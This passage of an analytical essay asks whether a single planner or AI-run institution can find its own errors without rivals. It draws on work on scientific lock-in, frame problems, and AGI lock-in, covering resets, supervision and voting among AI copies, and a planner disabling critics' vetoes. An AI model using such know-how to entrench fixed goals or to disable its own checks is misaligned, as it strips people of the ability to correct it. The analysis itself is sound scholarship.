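Selection among whole societies is a particularly poor test of what they know. Branwen gives the example of the peoples of the Americas who developed subtle techniques for preparing maize and cassava safely. Their numbers later collapsed because of epidemics and conquest, which had nothing to do with those techniques. Large societies also rarely die out and have many thousands of customs, so their survival provides almost no information about any one custom.

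Outer selection may also remove things the planner values, such as the play, art and friendship that disappear in Bostrom's scenario. Protecting them would be an error by the standard of survival, but not by the planner's own standard. Survival could test a civilization's criteria only if the civilization valued survival above everything else.

### When the whole framework is wrong

A planner with good criteria may still be using the wrong theories. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that even science as a whole gets stuck in this way. Give every possible scientific framework $f$ a cost $C(f)$, which is higher if the framework leaves more unexplained, is harder to calculate with or obscures how nature works. Scientists mostly make small changes that reduce the cost:

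$$f_{t+1} = f_t - \eta\,\nabla C(f_t).$$

Here $\nabla C$ is the direction in which the cost rises fastest, and $\eta$ is how quickly scientists adopt changes. Progress stops when no small change helps, even if a very different framework would be better. Suppose five frameworks stand in a row, with costs of 5, 3, 4, 6 and 1. Scientists who start with the first will move to the second and stay there, because both of its neighbours are worse. Scientists who start with the fourth will move to the fifth, which has the lowest cost.

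Mabrok blames habits of thought, familiar notation, and the way journals and funders reward work within the existing framework. One example is the standard theory of how wings produce lift, which dates from about 1910 and works only for wings with a single sharp trailing edge. In 2022 Haithem Taha and a colleague published a theory that also covers other shapes. It uses a principle from nineteenth-century mechanics that the pioneers of flight could have used.

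Nobody can calculate $C$, so the claim that much better frameworks exist across the sciences is a conjecture. Mabrok also suggests that the Navier–Stokes problem was hard to solve partly because the equations are the wrong language for fluids, but the proof that OpenAI published in September 2026 uses those equations. The theory of lift is a better example, though it supports both sides. Scientists missed an alternative for a century, but then one of them found it without a rival scientific community having to replace the existing one.

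Mabrok expects AI to inherit the content of human science without the careers and funding that keep people attached to it. AI could also search old literature for abandoned methods that might solve current problems. But a model trained on human writing may also learn which ideas people dismiss. Mabrok also acknowledges the danger that AI could make the present framework so productive that nobody would have a reason to leave it.

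Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues more generally that every analysis starts with a choice of what to include, which Fauriat calls its frame. A factor left out of the frame does not add to the uncertainty the analysis reports, because it does not appear in the analysis at all. For example, a turkey that a farmer feeds every morning becomes more confident each day that food will come, and is most confident just before the farmer kills it for the holiday.

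Fauriat concludes that no procedure can certify its own frame, even with more computing power. A procedure for checking whether a frame is adequate would need its own list of things to check, and that list might leave something out. Checking the list would require another procedure with another list, and so on.

The argument is sound, and it applies to a superintelligence as much as to a person. It also applies to competing firms. Before 2008, banks competed fiercely, but the risk models that Fauriat describes did not include the possibility that mortgages in many places would fail together. When firms all overlook the same possibility, competition may not reveal it until all of them are in trouble.

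A planner can also notice that its frame is inadequate even if it cannot certify that any frame is adequate. Suppose it makes 100 separate forecasts, each with 90 per cent confidence, and only 60 come true. If its confidence were justified, it would expect 90 to come true, give or take about three. It therefore knows that something is wrong, even if it doesn't know what. Fauriat allows that a reasoner can learn of something outside its frame when somebody else points it out or when the reasoner runs into it while exploring. Neither requires replacing the reasoner.

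A planner can learn from a failed forecast only if it survives the failure, and the turkey did not survive its first. Failed forecasts also do not show a planner that its criterion is wrong. The mind that measures honesty by agreement could forecast perfectly how often its successors would agree with it, without discovering that agreement is the wrong measure.

### Rivals inside one planner

A planner could appoint rivals, much as Bostrom's singleton could allow experimentation. Mabrok proposes several ways for human institutions to do this. Funders could reserve a fixed share of their budgets for work that challenges basic assumptions, and support that work long enough for it to produce results. They could appoint red teams, reviewers whose job is to attack the foundations of a successful research programme. AI systems could redevelop a science from a different starting point, such as by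 building chemistry on electron density instead of on bonds between atoms. In the row of five frameworks, this would mean starting a second team at the fourth one, but the planner would still control copying, as a breeder does.

Human institutions show that a single planner can correct its own errors, and also how it can fail to. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after rubber seals failed in cold weather. Fauriat attributes this to an analysis that gave too little weight to the effect of temperature on the seals. NASA redesigned the joints and flew again in 1988, so it corrected the error without a rival agency replacing it. It corrected its habit of overruling engineers less thoroughly. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against it, and managers had overruled them. In 2003 NASA lost another shuttle,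 Columbia, after managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of possible damage to its wing.

Branwen suggests that pain acts as an outer loop inside a single organism, because it interrupts people's plans and they cannot switch it off. People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly. Researchers gave patients with numb hands and feet gloves and socks that warned of dangerous heat or pressure, but the patients ignored the warnings. When the researchers added electric shocks, some patients turned the device off, did the dangerous thing and turned it back on.

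A planner could treat its internal critics in the same way. To prevent this, it would have to give them resources and a veto that it could not withdraw when they became inconvenient. The veto would also have to cover attempts to abolish it. Branwen suggests that a superintelligent AI might not need pain if it could plan its movements flawlessly, but this does not apply to a planner that is still discovering its own errors.

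### Institutions that could last for a trillion years

Leitl argued that a brittle strain eventually destroys itself. If he is right, a planner that fails to correct its errors will not last. In *AGI and Lock-in*, however, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that an institution with unchallenged military and economic power, run by AI systems that share its goals, could pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Holden Karnofsky had called lock-in one of the weakest points in his own series of essays about the importance of this century, partly because no detailed report supported it.

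The institution would store its goals in many places and use error-correcting codes to keep the copies identical. It would regularly reset its AI systems to a version it had tested, and have other systems supervise them. It could also have several copies of an AI system vote on decisions. If each of three copies makes a certain mistake 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be wrong about three times in 10,000. With five copies, the majority will be wrong about once in 100,000. But if the copies make the mistake because they share a flaw, they will all make it at once, and the majority will be wrong 1 per cent of the time however many copies vote.

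Finnveden and colleagues also consider events that the institution did not foresee. They cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of ending human civilization or destroying it beyond recovery, or about once in a million years. They expect an AI civilization to survive most such disasters, since it could spread copies of everything it needed across the Earth and use power sources that do not depend on sunlight. Their main exception is alien civilizations, which might be stronger than the institution. They also mention physical events that nobody can yet predict. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

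An unforeseen moral or political question would be a different kind of threat. The institution could start several unaltered copies of its original AI, describe the situation to each in a different way, and let them discuss it. If they still disagreed, the institution could choose a safe but less than ideal option and avoid the question in future. In an extreme case, it could ban philosophy or stop all technological progress.

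A civilization would face fewer such surprises after what Finnveden and colleagues call technological maturity, the point at which all major technologies exist. New technologies have changed what people value in the past. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that farming made societies more accepting of hierarchy, and that printing helped Protestantism spread. After technological maturity, no major invention would remain to cause such changes. Wolfram's claim that there will always be more to invent casts some doubt on whether a civilization could reach that point, although endless minor inventions might not disturb it much. Finnveden and colleagues add that a sufficiently dominant institution could be stable much earlier, because no new technology would give a weak rival enough of an advantage.

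If Finnveden and colleagues are right, a planner could survive without competition, but its goals and beliefs may still be wrong. Several of the suggested safeguards would also prevent it from learning. For example, an institution that resets every AI whose values change will also reset the ones that had a good reason to change. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could block moral reflection as well as accidental drift, and that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. They suggest that an institution might instead allow only the few kinds of change it endorses, such as changes made through democratic votes or moral reflection.

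### What each side must show

A defender of competition has to identify an error that a planner's internal tests would miss and a rival's success would reveal. The Soviet Union may offer an example. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that members of the Soviet ruling party lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. The party did not control those countries, and a world government would have no such countries for comparison.

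A planner could try to reproduce the comparison by letting regions live under different rules and allowing people to move between them. A defender of competition would have to explain why comparing these regions could not reveal the same error. One possible reason is that the planner would decide how much the rules could differ, and might close any region whose success threatened the planner.

The planner has to show that its internal rivals are independent enough to find its mistakes, which is difficult to do from their results. Suppose two teams review the same plan. One finds 20 faults, and the other finds 15, including 10 of those 20. If the teams work independently, the second team has probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests that there are 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain.

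Now suppose that both teams are copies of the planner and find the same 20 faults. The same calculation gives an estimate of 20 faults in total, but there might be 30, with ten that neither copy can see. Complete agreement could mean that the plan has no other faults or that the reviewers have the same blind spots.

The planner could insert faults into a plan and count how many the teams found, but it could insert only faults it had thought of. Old discoveries might provide a better test. The planner could train a team only on records from before 1905, when Einstein published his special theory of relativity, and see whether the team questioned the assumption that time passes at the same rate for everyone. If it did, the planner would have some evidence that such a team can reject a framework that nearly everyone shares. A team that never questioned the assumption would be a poor choice for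 finding mistakes in the planner's current theories.
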